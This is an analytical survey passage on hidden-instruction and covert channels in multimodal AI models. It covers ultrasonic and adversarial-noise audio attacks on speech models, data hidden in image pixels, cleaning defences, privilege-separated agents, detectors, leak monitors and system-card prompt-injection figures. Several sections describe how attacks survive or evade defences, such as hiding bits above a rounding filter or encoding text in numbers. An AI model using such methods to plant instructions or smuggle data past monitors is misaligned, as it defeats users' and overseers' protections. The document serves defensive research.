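In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) used the weights of Qwen2-Audio, an open model, to compute bursts of noise that made it write a wake phrase or a short command. When they played the wake-phrase noise from a laptop and recorded it on a phone, it worked in all ten trials if they had prepared it for the distortions of playback, but never if they hadn't. Simple processing of the recording often stopped the attack.

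In *Sirens' Whisper*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) used ordinary loudspeakers to play speech at frequencies near the upper limit of hearing, to try to make models answer forbidden requests. They needed no access to the models' weights. Against Grok-4, the average compliance score was 0.78 out of 1 at one metre and 0.76 at four metres. In a listening test, 32 people tried to tell background sound with a hidden request from background sound alone. They were right 47.5% to 52.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

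In the Grok-4 test, a separate service transcribed the recording first, as in older voice systems. With background noise, only 2% to 4% of the words in the transcript were wrong, so nearly all of a spoken message reached the model. The method also worked on two models that process sound directly, with compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.58.

*Piggybacking on Perception* covers a wider range of ways to disguise commands. The researchers mixed commands into recordings of a user speaking and tested them on 11 models. Across ten methods, the attacks succeeded 49% of the time on average. An ultrasonic method reached 82% and commands in a foreign language 72%, while whispered commands reached only 6%. Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable model, at 69%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the least, at 27%. But without an attack, Flash-Lite carried out only 42% of ordinary requests, compared with 93% for Gemini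 3 Pro, so its lower attack success rate may be partly because it is worse at following spoken requests in general.

In physical tests at half a metre, average success fell from 69% when the loudspeaker faced the device to 28% when it was turned 90 degrees. At two to five metres, a foreign-language command worked in 10 of 12 cases. The researchers also had 20 volunteers talk to a commercial AI phone during attacks. Ultrasonic commands succeeded about 60% of the time and few volunteers noticed them, but they required an amplifier and a special loudspeaker. When the commands were in dialect or a foreign language, volunteers often noticed a voice but didn't understand it.

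Another approach adds the same short sound to the start of any recording. In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025), one such sound, which resembles random noise, made Qwen2-Audio transcribe English speech when its text instruction was to translate the speech into French. The attacker chooses among only a few tasks, so the results measure whether the attack succeeds but provide little evidence of how long a hidden message could be.

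### Message length and duration

Of these studies of current models, only Roh and colleagues' varied message length systematically. They altered 25-second music clips to make Qwen2-Audio write a chosen text of 2 to 32 words, then compressed the clips as a messaging service might. The attack worked reliably for texts of up to eight words at all but the strongest compression. Success declined at 15 to 20 words and collapsed at around 32. These thresholds are rough because the study tested only three clips per condition.

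Eight words in 25 seconds is about 0.3 words per second. That would be about 5 bits per second if each word were a token carrying the full 17 bits, but ordinary phrases carry less. Roh and colleagues did not look for the shortest clip that would work, so this isn't a maximum. Sadasivan and colleagues used two seconds of noise to make the same model write six-word commands, which is about nine times as many words per second. Their noise did not have to preserve a piece of music or survive compression, which probably explains much of the difference.

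| Work | Through the air? | Message length | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | No | Fixed replies | Usually 15 seconds; also tested shorter clips |
| Roh and colleagues | No | Varied from 2 to 32 words | 25 seconds in the length test |
| Sadasivan and colleagues | Yes | Three fixed phrases | 2 or 4 seconds |
| Ling and colleagues | Yes, up to 4 metres | Not varied | Under a minute |
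| *Piggybacking on Perception* | Yes, up to 5 metres | Not varied | Not reported |

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an information rate in bits per second for a current audio model. The studies above measure success, and a few also report lengths and durations, but none draws messages from a large known set and calculates how much information gets through.

Even a measured rate would need an accompanying time limit, as in Moskowitz and Kang's small message criterion. An assistant that listens only briefly after each request might miss the end of a slow message, but one that listens throughout a meeting could receive all of it.

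## What narrows these channels, and at what cost?

Designers of secure systems could eliminate a covert channel, limit it or audit its use. They often had to settle for limiting it, usually by adding noise or delay, which also made the system worse for ordinary users.

### Noise and delay in older systems

The receiver in a timing channel needs a clock to measure how long something takes. Hu, of Digital Equipment Corporation, therefore reduced the accuracy of every clock a program could use, a technique called fuzzy time. The company used fuzzy time in its VAX security kernel, which it designed to meet class A1.

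Gray's *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* describes one channel that fuzzy time was meant to slow. Several processors share a bus, the path to the computer's memory. The sender floods the bus with requests for a millisecond to send a 1, or makes no requests for a millisecond to send a 0. The receiver detects whether its own requests slow down, and so gets 1,000 bits per second. Under fuzzy time, the kernel holds back every event that could serve as a clock tick, such as the end of a disk operation, and releases them at random intervals that average 20 milliseconds. The receiver then gets about 50 readings a second, and the sender can't detect when each one starts.

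According to the developers, fuzzy time added an overhead of 5% to 6% of processor use when several programs were running. Gray pointed out that they had not analysed response time, although every disk request and every reply now waits for a tick. Programs also lose access to an accurate clock, which may make fuzzy time unusable for real-time systems.

The benefit was uncertain too. Hu reported that the bus channel carried less than 10 bits per second under fuzzy time, but Gray learned that this was the speed of an attack the team had built and run. That speed is only a lower bound on the channel's capacity, because a better attack might be faster. Gray tried to calculate the capacity but failed. Trostle (1993) modelled a system with the same 20-millisecond average and predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits per second. This may not be the channel that Hu's team tested, since one of Trostle's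 proposed remedies was to redesign the scheduler.

Gray proposed making the bus switch at random between normal sharing and fixed turns, which has a calculable effect on the channel's capacity. Fixed turns close the channel, but they limit each of n processors to 1/n of the bus, even when the others are idle. Gray estimated that the channel carries a little under 700 bits per second if the bus always shares normally, and that the capacity falls almost in proportion as fixed turns become more common. Reducing the capacity below 10 bits per second would mean sharing normally only about 1.5% of the time.

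Moskowitz and Kang worked out a similar trade-off for a database that keeps copies of its data at several security levels. An update goes through only if every user with a copy votes to commit it. If anyone votes to abort, the low-level user who requested it is notified and has to try again. A Trojan horse with access to secrets can therefore send a 1 by voting to abort and a 0 by voting to commit. Other users sometimes abort for their own reasons, which turns some 0s into 1s. The system could add noise by making such aborts more frequent.

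If each user aborts with probability p and there are n users besides the sender and receiver, a 0 arrives correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When no Trojan horse is present, an update takes an average of 1/(1 − p)ⁿ⁺² attempts. The table shows results for 13 other users, the case Moskowitz and Kang plotted. The capacities come from the standard formula for a channel in which only 0s can arrive incorrectly.

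| Chance that each user aborts | Capacity, bits per attempt | Average attempts per ordinary update |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.33 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 4.9 |
| 20% | 0.03 | 28 |

Cutting the capacity to about a seventh makes everyone wait five times as long, and further reductions cost even more.

The tradeoff is not always this bad. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) considers a low-level system that sends messages to a high-level one. The sender needs acknowledgements to tell whether a message was lost, but a Trojan horse in the high-level system can signal by delaying them. If an acknowledgement takes at least a millisecond, this channel can carry up to 1,000 bits per second.

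Their solution, the pump, is a trusted device between the two systems. It stores each message and sends the acknowledgement itself, after a random delay based on the high-level system's recent average response time. When no Trojan horse is present, the sender therefore waits about as long as it would without the pump. Moskowitz and Kang added that the pump makes even very short messages hard to send quickly.

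The pump works because the legitimate content of an acknowledgement is separate from its timing, so the device can randomise the timing without changing the content. In a picture, however, the same pixels may carry both a hidden instruction and what the user wants the model to see.

### Cleaning pictures and recordings

Software can still try to remove details that an attacker needs and the user does not. Shrinking a picture, for example, can make an attacker's small letters unreadable, but it does the same to small print the user wants read. Wei and colleagues' document-reading model transcribed long pages less accurately when it received them as fewer vision tokens. An attacker whose instruction takes only 20 text tokens can print it larger, so shrinking may make a contract or a spreadsheet unreadable before it stops the instruction. Shrinking can also make an instruction appear, as in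 the calendar theft.

Recompression works best against attackers who did not expect it. It destroys data hidden in the lowest bits of pixels, but other methods hide data that survives JPEG compression. Roh and colleagues designed audio clips to survive compression, and these could still deliver short messages after it. Sadasivan and colleagues' wake-phrase noise worked through a loudspeaker only when they had designed it to withstand the distortion.

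Both studies measured success rates, not how many bits remain after cleaning. Metere did estimate the remaining capacity, but for a monitor that cleans outgoing data. The monitor, from the company Enclawed, cleans text, images and audio before an agent sends them, in case the agent is leaking secrets.

### Estimating residual capacity

Metere built fifteen encoders, each of which hides random bits in an ordinary message, and a matching decoder for each. A test hides bits X, passes the message through the monitor and has the decoder produce its best guess, Y. The results give the share of trials in which each combination of X and Y occurred, and from these shares one can calculate the mutual information:

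I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

This is the same quantity as H(X) − H(X|Y), in a form that suits a table of counts.

A finite test makes the result too high on average, because random guesses will match some of the hidden bits slightly more or less often than expected. Metere therefore subtracts the Miller–Madow correction:

(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2)

Here r and c are the numbers of possible values of X and Y, and N is the number of test bits. When X and Y are single bits and N = 1,000, the correction is about 0.0007 bits. Negative results count as zero.

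The correction matters when a channel is nearly closed. A decoder that guesses at random might be right 52% of the time in a short test. The simpler approach of applying the binary symmetric channel formula to that accuracy would give a leak of about 0.001 bits per hidden bit, when the true leak is zero.

Tests can miss small but real leaks in the same way. Detecting a leak of 0.0001 bits per colour value would take tens of thousands of test bits. Across a picture with 3,145,728 colour values, that leak would total about 315 bits, nearly as many as the 340-bit instruction in the earlier examples.

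For images, the monitor reduces colour depth by rounding each colour value to one of 64 evenly spaced levels, which changes it by at most 2. Metere tested this setting, along with gentler and harsher ones, against one attacker who used the lowest bit of each blue value and another who had moved to the second-lowest.

| Levels per colour | Lowest bit recovered | Second-lowest bit recovered | Largest change |
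|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (no change) | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 128 | 50.0% | 100% | 1 |
| 64 | 50.6% | 50.0% | 2 |
| 32 | 50.8% | 51.3% | 4 |

Guessing would achieve a rate of 50%. With 128 levels, the second attacker recovers everything, so a defence that looks perfect against the textbook method fails when the attacker hides the data one bit higher. Using 64 levels would fail in the same way, as Metere acknowledges, because data in the third-lowest bit would survive. Each further bit the defender destroys roughly doubles the largest change to the picture, and at 32 levels the difference starts to become visible in some areas.

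Metere also tried rounding only one randomly chosen colour of each pixel to 128 levels. The attacker's bits survived in two thirds of the pixels, and half of the others were correct by chance, so the decoder was right 83.3% of the time. If the errors are independent, this leaves about 0.35 bits per pixel, or more than 5,000 bits in the 128 by 128 test picture. An attacker could use an error-correcting code to get a message through, so random rounding is a poor substitute for treating every pixel.

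In audio, the monitor removes frequencies that people can't hear, along with sounds far weaker than the loudest one. This reduced recovery of data hidden in ultrasound from 100% to 52.7%, and of data hidden in tones 60 decibels below the loudest sound from 99.4% to 51.1%. Metere makes no general claim about data hidden in audible tones, because a filter strong enough to remove it would also destroy speech and music.

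The estimated capacity of fourteen of the fifteen encoders fell to zero when every part of the monitor was active. In the default mode, several text stages only log what they find, and four text channels still carried their full payload, including one that encodes data in the choice of synonyms.

The exception was an encoder that varies the average brightness of each image. Removing that channel completely would require giving a dark chart and a bright chart the same average brightness. The monitor instead rounds the average to one of eight levels, which limits the channel to 3 bits per image but does not affect an attacker who sends only one.

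An estimate of zero applies only to a particular encoder and decoder, so it has the same weakness that Gray found in the tests of fuzzy time. It is stronger evidence when we also know why the data can't survive, as when rounding removes the lowest bits. Metere measured the damage to images by changes in pixel values, and we can't infer from those how much worse a model would perform on the images.

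Reducing the colour depth of incoming pictures would mainly block data in the lowest bits, which models have no obvious way to read. Readable text would survive, as would most of an adversarial perturbation with a budget of 8/255, since rounding moves a value by at most 2. Filtering ultrasound out of audio would also do little. A recording with 16,000 values a second can't contain frequencies above 8,000 hertz, so many models never receive ultrasound. Attacks that use it rely on the microphone to turn it into audible speech, which the filter would let through.

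Cleaning also prevents some legitimate work. Rounding an image's pixels prevents anyone from checking whether it is an exact digital copy, and removing ultrasound from a recording prevents anyone from using it to study bat calls. Metere's monitor does not alter media that carries a valid digital signature from an approved source, but a picture from a stranger's web page won't have one.

### Letting only fixed answers through

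A different approach limits what the model reading the picture can pass on, in case an attacker takes control of it. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into a quarantined model, which reads untrusted material but can't take actions, and a privileged model, which chooses the actions without reading that material. The quarantined model can send the privileged model only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true/false values and choices from a list that the developer wrote in advance.

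The researchers built three agents this way and compared them with ordinary versions.

- **Shopping.** The quarantined model gives each product review two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged model sees the median scores and the number of reviews.
- **Scheduling.** The quarantined model reads a correspondent's emails and picks the times they suggest from a list of one-hour slots. It can also store a description of the meeting, which the software copies into the calendar without showing it to the privileged model.
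- **Fixing bugs.** The quarantined model reads a bug report and returns a category of bug, an estimate of the scope of the repair, and a list of suspicious places in the code, each identified by a file number and line numbers.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, protected | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
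| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing bugs | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The design should produce zeros, and the tests used only one injected text per agent, so most of the confidence has to come from the design. How much the restriction hurts performance depends on the task. A meeting time can be chosen from a fixed list without losing anything important, but a bug report often contains an explanation that a list of file and line numbers can't replace. Jacob and colleagues removed feature requests from the bug-fixing test. Performance would probably have dropped more on those, because a request for something new is hard to express as a choice from an existing list.

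The protection also has to last beyond one task. The scheduling agent's privileged model doesn't read the meeting description during the task, but the description ends up in the user's calendar, which the model can read. The agent would have to treat that entry as untrusted in later tasks.

All three tests used text, but the method doesn't depend on the form of the input. A quarantined model could process a screenshot or recording and return the same kinds of answer. An instruction hidden in faint letters or a perturbation could then reach the privileged model only as one of the permitted values.

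### Counting the options

A fixed list of options gives an upper bound on capacity without any testing. One choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits, so a choice from a list of 256 carries at most 8 bits. The bound holds even if the attacker controls the quarantined model completely, because later processing can't add information about the attacker's message once that message has been reduced to one of N values.

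In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) apply this to software that Amazon researchers built for running agents. In their example, an agent sorts bug reports that anyone can write. A temporary model with no permissions reads each page and answers one question about it, and the software converts the reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear". Each page can therefore influence the agent by at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. This limit holds only if the agent learns nothing from how long the answer took or whether the temporary model crashed.

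Eisenach and colleagues apply the same reasoning to leaks. Suppose an agent with access to private source code sends messages to a second agent, which searches the web, and the messages are padded to a fixed total of k bytes. If these messages are the only connection between the two agents, whatever the second agent transmits can reveal at most 8k bits about the code. The total must be fixed because a varying length would itself carry information. They note that their software does not yet enforce such a budget.

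*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) applies the bound to tool calls. If a policy permits N kinds of action and blocks everything else, each call has N + 1 possible outcomes and carries at most log₂(N + 1) bits, or about 3.5 bits when N is ten. But this counts only the kind of action. A call to send an email also contains an address and text, which can carry far more, so the figure bounds the whole call only if the policy restricts those too.

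The bits also add up across answers. A hundred answers limited to 1.58 bits each could carry 158 bits in total if the attacker controlled every page and the agent remembered all the answers, so a useful limit has to cover the whole task.

### Few bits or no free text?

The bug-fixing agent suggests that the security of these designs comes mainly from how the privileged agent uses the values it receives, rather than from the small number of bits. The privileged agent looks up the places the values refer to and never reads the values as sentences. In a repository with 4,096 files of up to 1,024 lines, a file number carries up to 12 bits, two line numbers up to 20, and a choice among the eight roles that a piece of code can have up to 3, for a total of up to 35 bits per suspicious place. Ten places could carry 350 bits, more than the 340-bit maximum for a 20-token instruction.

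Jacob and colleagues say that a number can't contain a command, which is true only as long as nothing turns the number back into text. A 64-bit number can hold eight ordinary characters, so six such numbers could hold the whole 340-bit instruction. The researchers limit the length of lists for this reason. Sinha and Chavan showed the danger by hiding text in arrays of numbers.

Excluding free text means an attacker can't introduce an action that the developer never considered. Limiting bits as well leaves the attacker little room to smuggle text through numbers or to choose precisely among the remaining actions. A developer can get both protections by giving every number a range that suits the task. A review score from 0 to 10 carries at most 3.5 bits, whereas an unrestricted number can carry more than the shopping agent needs.

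Neither restriction ensures that the answer is correct. A dishonest review can still lead to a high score, and a page can still cause a wrong "no". Jacob and colleagues exclude such deception from their definition of prompt injection, but the distinction may not matter much to the user if the agent buys the wrong product either way.

Some tasks are impossible under these limits. An agent that can receive only numbers and fixed choices from a document can't carry out the steps in it, and it can't answer an unexpected question in an email. The agent can still show the user a summary, because the software can pass text to a person without passing it to the privileged model. If the only permitted answers are "yes", "no" and "unclear", the agent can't even copy a price from a photographed receipt. A developer can permit a number for the price, but has to anticipate the need.

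### Detection and auditing

A detector leaves the channel open and is meant to block only the inputs that misuse it, so in principle it rules out no tasks. Its usefulness depends on how many attacks it misses and how many harmless inputs it blocks. Chen and colleagues' detector for hidden audio caught fewer attacks once the attacker adapted to it, and each of the statistical detectors in Pathade's study missed most of the altered pictures. Jacob and colleagues argue that prompt injection detectors need an extremely low false alarm rate and that many existing ones don't achieve it.

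Suppose one picture in 10,000 contains a hidden instruction, and a detector catches 93% of such pictures but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Among 10,000 pictures, it would raise about 100 false alarms and at most one real one, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. If the system blocks every flagged picture, users lose 1% of their harmless pictures. If it asks the user each time, the user may start dismissing the warnings without reading them.

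Metere's monitor combines auditing with a limit on capacity. It estimates how many hidden bits each outgoing message could contain and keeps a running total for each destination. Base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols, counts as up to 6 bits per character. When the total exceeds a budget that refills over time, the monitor can delay or block further suspicious messages. It overestimates on purpose, so a harmless attachment can use up the budget. Applying the same accounting to incoming pictures would require a much tighter bound, because a ceiling of millions of bits would exhaust any sensible budget on the first one.

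Auditing suits slow leaks because an administrator may notice one before it has finished. But a hidden instruction can do its damage in a single action, and a log entry then comes too late unless somebody can reverse the action. The L3M software saves a file's old contents before an agent changes it and can restore them, but it can't take back an email or a request to a website. If an action can't be undone and nobody has limited its reach in advance, a second model reviews it by default, and a person decides if the two models still disagree. When no person is available, the software rejects the disputed action, so an agent working overnight may have to leave that part of its task until morning.

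## Could a multimodal system be certified against a capacity limit?

The Orange Book required developers to measure covert channels but set no maximum rate. Its international successor, the Common Criteria, kept covert channel analysis as a separate requirement for some years, and there was then a plan to merge it into a more general one. AI companies now regularly publish security measurements of their models, but these companies count successful attacks and don't measure capacity.

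### After the Orange Book

Under the Common Criteria, a document sets out what a product is supposed to do for security, and an evaluator checks the product against it at a chosen level of assurance. Version 2.1 (1999) aligned the text with the international standard ISO/IEC 15408. Version 2.2 (2004) still listed covert channel analysis as its own family of requirements.

The June 2005 notice *Common Criteria Version 3.0 Update* announced that the draft of the next version would move covert channels into vulnerability analysis, the general search for weaknesses in a product. It noted that covert channel analysis applies only to products that enforce an information-flow policy. More broadly, the revision aimed to cut work that added little assurance. Under the old rules, evaluators examined every part of a product's security functions, including parts "that no security professional would ever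 bother with".

In the draft, vulnerability analysis would "perhaps" include covert channels. The same revision dropped a second kind of rating, in which vendors stated how strong their probabilistic mechanisms were. The foreword to version 3.1 of the Common Criteria (2006) gives nearly the same aims for the revision.

Most AI assistants enforce no information-flow policy, so an evaluator who followed the draft's reasoning would not look for covert channels in them. The evaluator would look for them in a system like FIDES, which does enforce such a policy. Secure Xenix and the VAX security kernel, whose developers measured covert channels, both had mandatory information-flow policies.

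### How companies report prompt injection

AI companies publish test results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety at release. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, from 1 September 2026, gives separate results for coding, tool use, graphical interfaces and web browsing. In the table, "scenarios" are the test situations in which at least one attack succeeded. The last column shows results with added software that inspects what tools return before the model acts on it and, for the browser, a second check that can block dangerous actions.

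| Test | Attempts per scenario | Source of the attacks | Success without added safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 | Attacker trained on the same scenarios | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | The same, with longer and more varied training | 56.87%, 38 scenarios | 12.80%, 36 scenarios |
| Graphical interface, 14 scenarios | 200 | Attacker optimised on the test cases | 0.07%, 2 scenarios | 0.07%, 2 scenarios |
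| Browser, 110 scenarios | 10 | Attacks developed against an older Claude model | 2.64%, 10 scenarios | 0%, none |

The two units can give very different success rates. In the first coding test, fewer than one attempt in ten succeeded, but the attacker eventually got through in more than three quarters of the scenarios. If the 110 browser scenarios were a random sample, even zero successes among them would be compatible with a weakness in up to about 2.7% of similar situations.

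The number of attempts matters just as much. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that, without safeguards, attacks through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach about 79%. The slower rise suggests that some scenarios were easy to attack while others resisted almost every attempt.

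Anthropic also used a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with AI developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It contains 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public competitions, and the attacks don't adapt to the model under test. An attacker had a 1.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Fable 5.1, compared with 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company.

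None of these results isolates the effect of images. The tests on graphical interfaces come closest, since models usually receive the interface as a screenshot. In Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks in these tests reached a 4.1% success rate within 15 attempts, against 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. But the agent's tasks also differed between these settings, so the gap doesn't show that an instruction works better as a picture than as text. The browser test pools attacks delivered in screenshots with attacks delivered as page text. Anthropic gives no injection results for audio or for adversarial perturbations.

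OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted indirect prompt injection in 99.79% of queries, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, so the failure rate fell about eighteenfold. The attacks came from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. OpenAI also trains its models to resist attacks of this kind, so Astra may be less robust against a different attacker. The 99.79% figure is an average over queries and does not separate images or audio from text. In OpenAI's separate image tests, the user makes a forbidden request with text and a picture. These tests measure resistance to misuse, so a model could do well on them and still follow a command hidden in a screenshot.

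### Measuring leaks per query

Two recent papers express the security of language models in bits, though neither deals with images or audio. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) model an attacker who repeatedly queries a model to learn some information about it, T, which in one case is the developer's secret instructions. Each reply gives the attacker a signal, Z, which may be only the answer or may also include the model's visible reasoning or the probabilities it assigned to each token. One query then leaks I(Z;T) bits.

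According to their main theorem, an attacker who wants to fail with a probability of at most ε needs at least

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

queries, where I is the most that any one query can leak. If each reply leaks 0.01 bits, reducing the risk of failure to 1% would take about 660 queries. At 0.1 bits per reply, it would take about 66.

The theorem can't be right in this general form. Suppose T is a yes-or-no fact, with both answers equally likely, and the model's reply reveals it. One query leaks 1 bit and leaves no uncertainty, but by the formula, an error rate of 1% would take at least about seven queries, and lower rates would take more. The proof wrongly requires log₂(1/ε) bits even when the secret contains only one.

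Kaneko and Baldwin also derive a version for a secret with K possible values, which avoids this problem when the values are equally likely:

N ≥ [(1 − ε) log₂ K − 1] / I

To recover a 340-bit secret with an error rate of 1%, an attacker needs about 336 bits of information. If each reply leaks at most 1 bit, that takes at least 336 queries.

The experiments covered seven models and three kinds of attack: extracting a developer's instructions, jailbreaking, and recovering text that researchers had tried to make a model forget. Attackers that adapted each query to earlier replies needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answers, about a hundred when they also saw token probabilities, and a few dozen when they saw the full reasoning. The number of queries was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated leak. Attackers that only reworded their requests needed far more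 queries and did not follow this pattern.

The inverse relationship is useful for deciding how much a service should reveal, but a certifier would need an upper bound on the leak. Kaneko and Baldwin used methods that give lower bounds on mutual information, which can underestimate the leak and make a system look safer than it is.

The query count also applies only indirectly to hidden instructions. An attacker who plants a picture on a web page may never see the assistant's reply, and may need the picture to work only once. But the attacker can first test many pictures on their own copy of the assistant, and a limit on what each reply reveals could slow this testing.

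### A budget for code prompts

Tai (2026), in *The Security Budget of Code-LLM Prompt Hardening*, proves a limit for models that write programs. An attacker slightly alters a prompt p to get a second prompt, p̃. The model writes program c from the first prompt and program c̃ from the second, and c\* is the correct program. Then

I(c\*; c) + I(c; c̃) ≤ H(c\*) + I(p; p̃)

The first term measures how much of the task the model captures, and the second measures how much the two programs have in common. Tai labels the second term "Sec" but defines it as retention, so it doesn't show whether an attack worked or whether the code is secure.

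The proof resembles the one for the robot bound described earlier. It applies only if the correct program follows from the prompt alone and the model writes the two programs independently, with nothing linking them except the prompts. The second condition rules out shared randomness, memory that carries over between runs, and retrieval or tool systems that keep a persistent state. Tai recommends auditing those as separate channels. An assistant that reads a screenshot, searches a mailbox and sends a message is likely to have several of them, so the inequality would cover only part of its behaviour.

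The budget is also loose. For HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, Tai compresses the correct solutions to get an upper bound on H(c\*) of 1,739 nats, or about 2,500 bits.

Tai then considers filters that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. If the task can still be worked out from both filtered prompts, the two must share at least the information that identifies the task. For a filter h and a task C,

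I(h(p); h(p̃)) ≥ H(C) − H(C|h(p)) − H(C|h(p̃))

From this, Tai calculates that any filter that passes a test of task performance with a 5% tolerance leaves at least 0.84 nats (1.2 bits) of shared information on HumanEval and at least 1.20 nats (1.7 bits) on MBPP, a second set of problems. Tai concludes that test scores alone can't certify a filter.

That conclusion is sound, but the remaining bits do not measure the attacker's influence. They would remain even if a filter removed every trace of the alteration, because both prompts would still describe the same task.

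### What a capacity rating would add

A rating in bits could make results easier to compare. Anthropic reports shares of attempts and of scenarios, while OpenAI reports an average per query, and nobody can convert one into the other without the underlying data. A limit of 3 bits on how much a picture or recording can influence an agent's next action would mean the same thing for any company's model.

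A buyer could compare ratings only if they covered similar actions, because twelve bits of hidden instruction are much less dangerous when they select a file for an agent to read than when they select a command for it to run.

A stronger reason to certify a limit is that it would cover the worst case. Anthropic's two coding tests used the same 40 scenarios, but the attacker's success rate against Claude Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% when Gray Swan trained the attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. A buyer relying on the first figure would have badly misjudged the risk. A proven limit on capacity would have stayed the same, because it doesn't depend on which attacks anyone has thought of.

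A capacity limit holds regardless of the attack only if it has been proved, and then only for the paths the analyst listed. A capacity estimated from tests, like those of the VAX kernel, can rise when someone finds a better attack, just as a success rate can.

### Objections to a rating

A capacity rating is easier to defend if it limits what comes out of a model rather than what enters it. Permitting only three answers, for example, limits each reply to 1.58 bits. To certify that limit, an evaluator would have to inspect the software that enforces the list, but could treat the model as a black box under the attacker's control. For image inputs, the provable ceilings are uselessly high, at millions of bits for a large picture, and critics can argue that nobody can analyse the learned parts of a model well enough to lower them.

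The rating would then apply only to agents built this way. An assistant that writes free text and passes it to its tools would still have a ceiling far too high to be useful.

Frequent updates are another problem, because a certificate that took a year to obtain would describe a model that few people still used. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 appeared three weeks after the card for Fable 5.1. By 11 November, Mowshowitz (2026) was reviewing the next card, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

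A test of one model can include answers from another, so the model's name doesn't fully identify what was measured. When Fable 5.1's safety classifiers flag a request as a possible cyber risk, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, including every one in which an attack succeeded. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. Adjusting the classifiers could therefore change the success rate without any change to Fable 5.1.

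A similar difficulty arose under the Common Criteria with databases that run on separately evaluated operating systems. *Common Criteria Version 3.0 Update* reports that there was no way to combine the two evaluation results, so evaluators had to examine the database and operating system together. The draft was to include a new class of requirements that would let them reuse some of the earlier work.

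A limit on outputs avoids much of this. If the bound comes from a list of permitted answers, it still holds when a company replaces the model or sends some requests to an older one. Evaluators would need to recheck the system only when the company changed the list, the software that enforces it, or the actions that depend on it. Developers may still change these often, since adding abilities to an agent usually means adding actions.

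The hardest objection to answer is that hidden instructions can do harm with very few bits. Anthropic describes an attacker who sends the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromises every agent that summarises it. Because the text never varies, the attacker makes no choice that a capacity measurement could detect, but each victim may still lose private messages. Moskowitz and Kang's small message criterion helps with short secrets, whose length can be compared with a limit, but it doesn't help when the harmful message may be a single "yes".

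A low limit is still useful here because it makes a complete review possible. Nobody can check the consequences of 2³⁴⁰ possible instructions, but a reviewer can check three answers one by one to find the worst an attacker could choose. If the answers sort bug reports, the worst outcome may be a misfiled report. If a "yes" releases a payment, the agent may be unsafe even at 1.58 bits, the capacity of three possible answers. The certificate would therefore have to list the permitted answers and what each one can trigger, as well as the limit.
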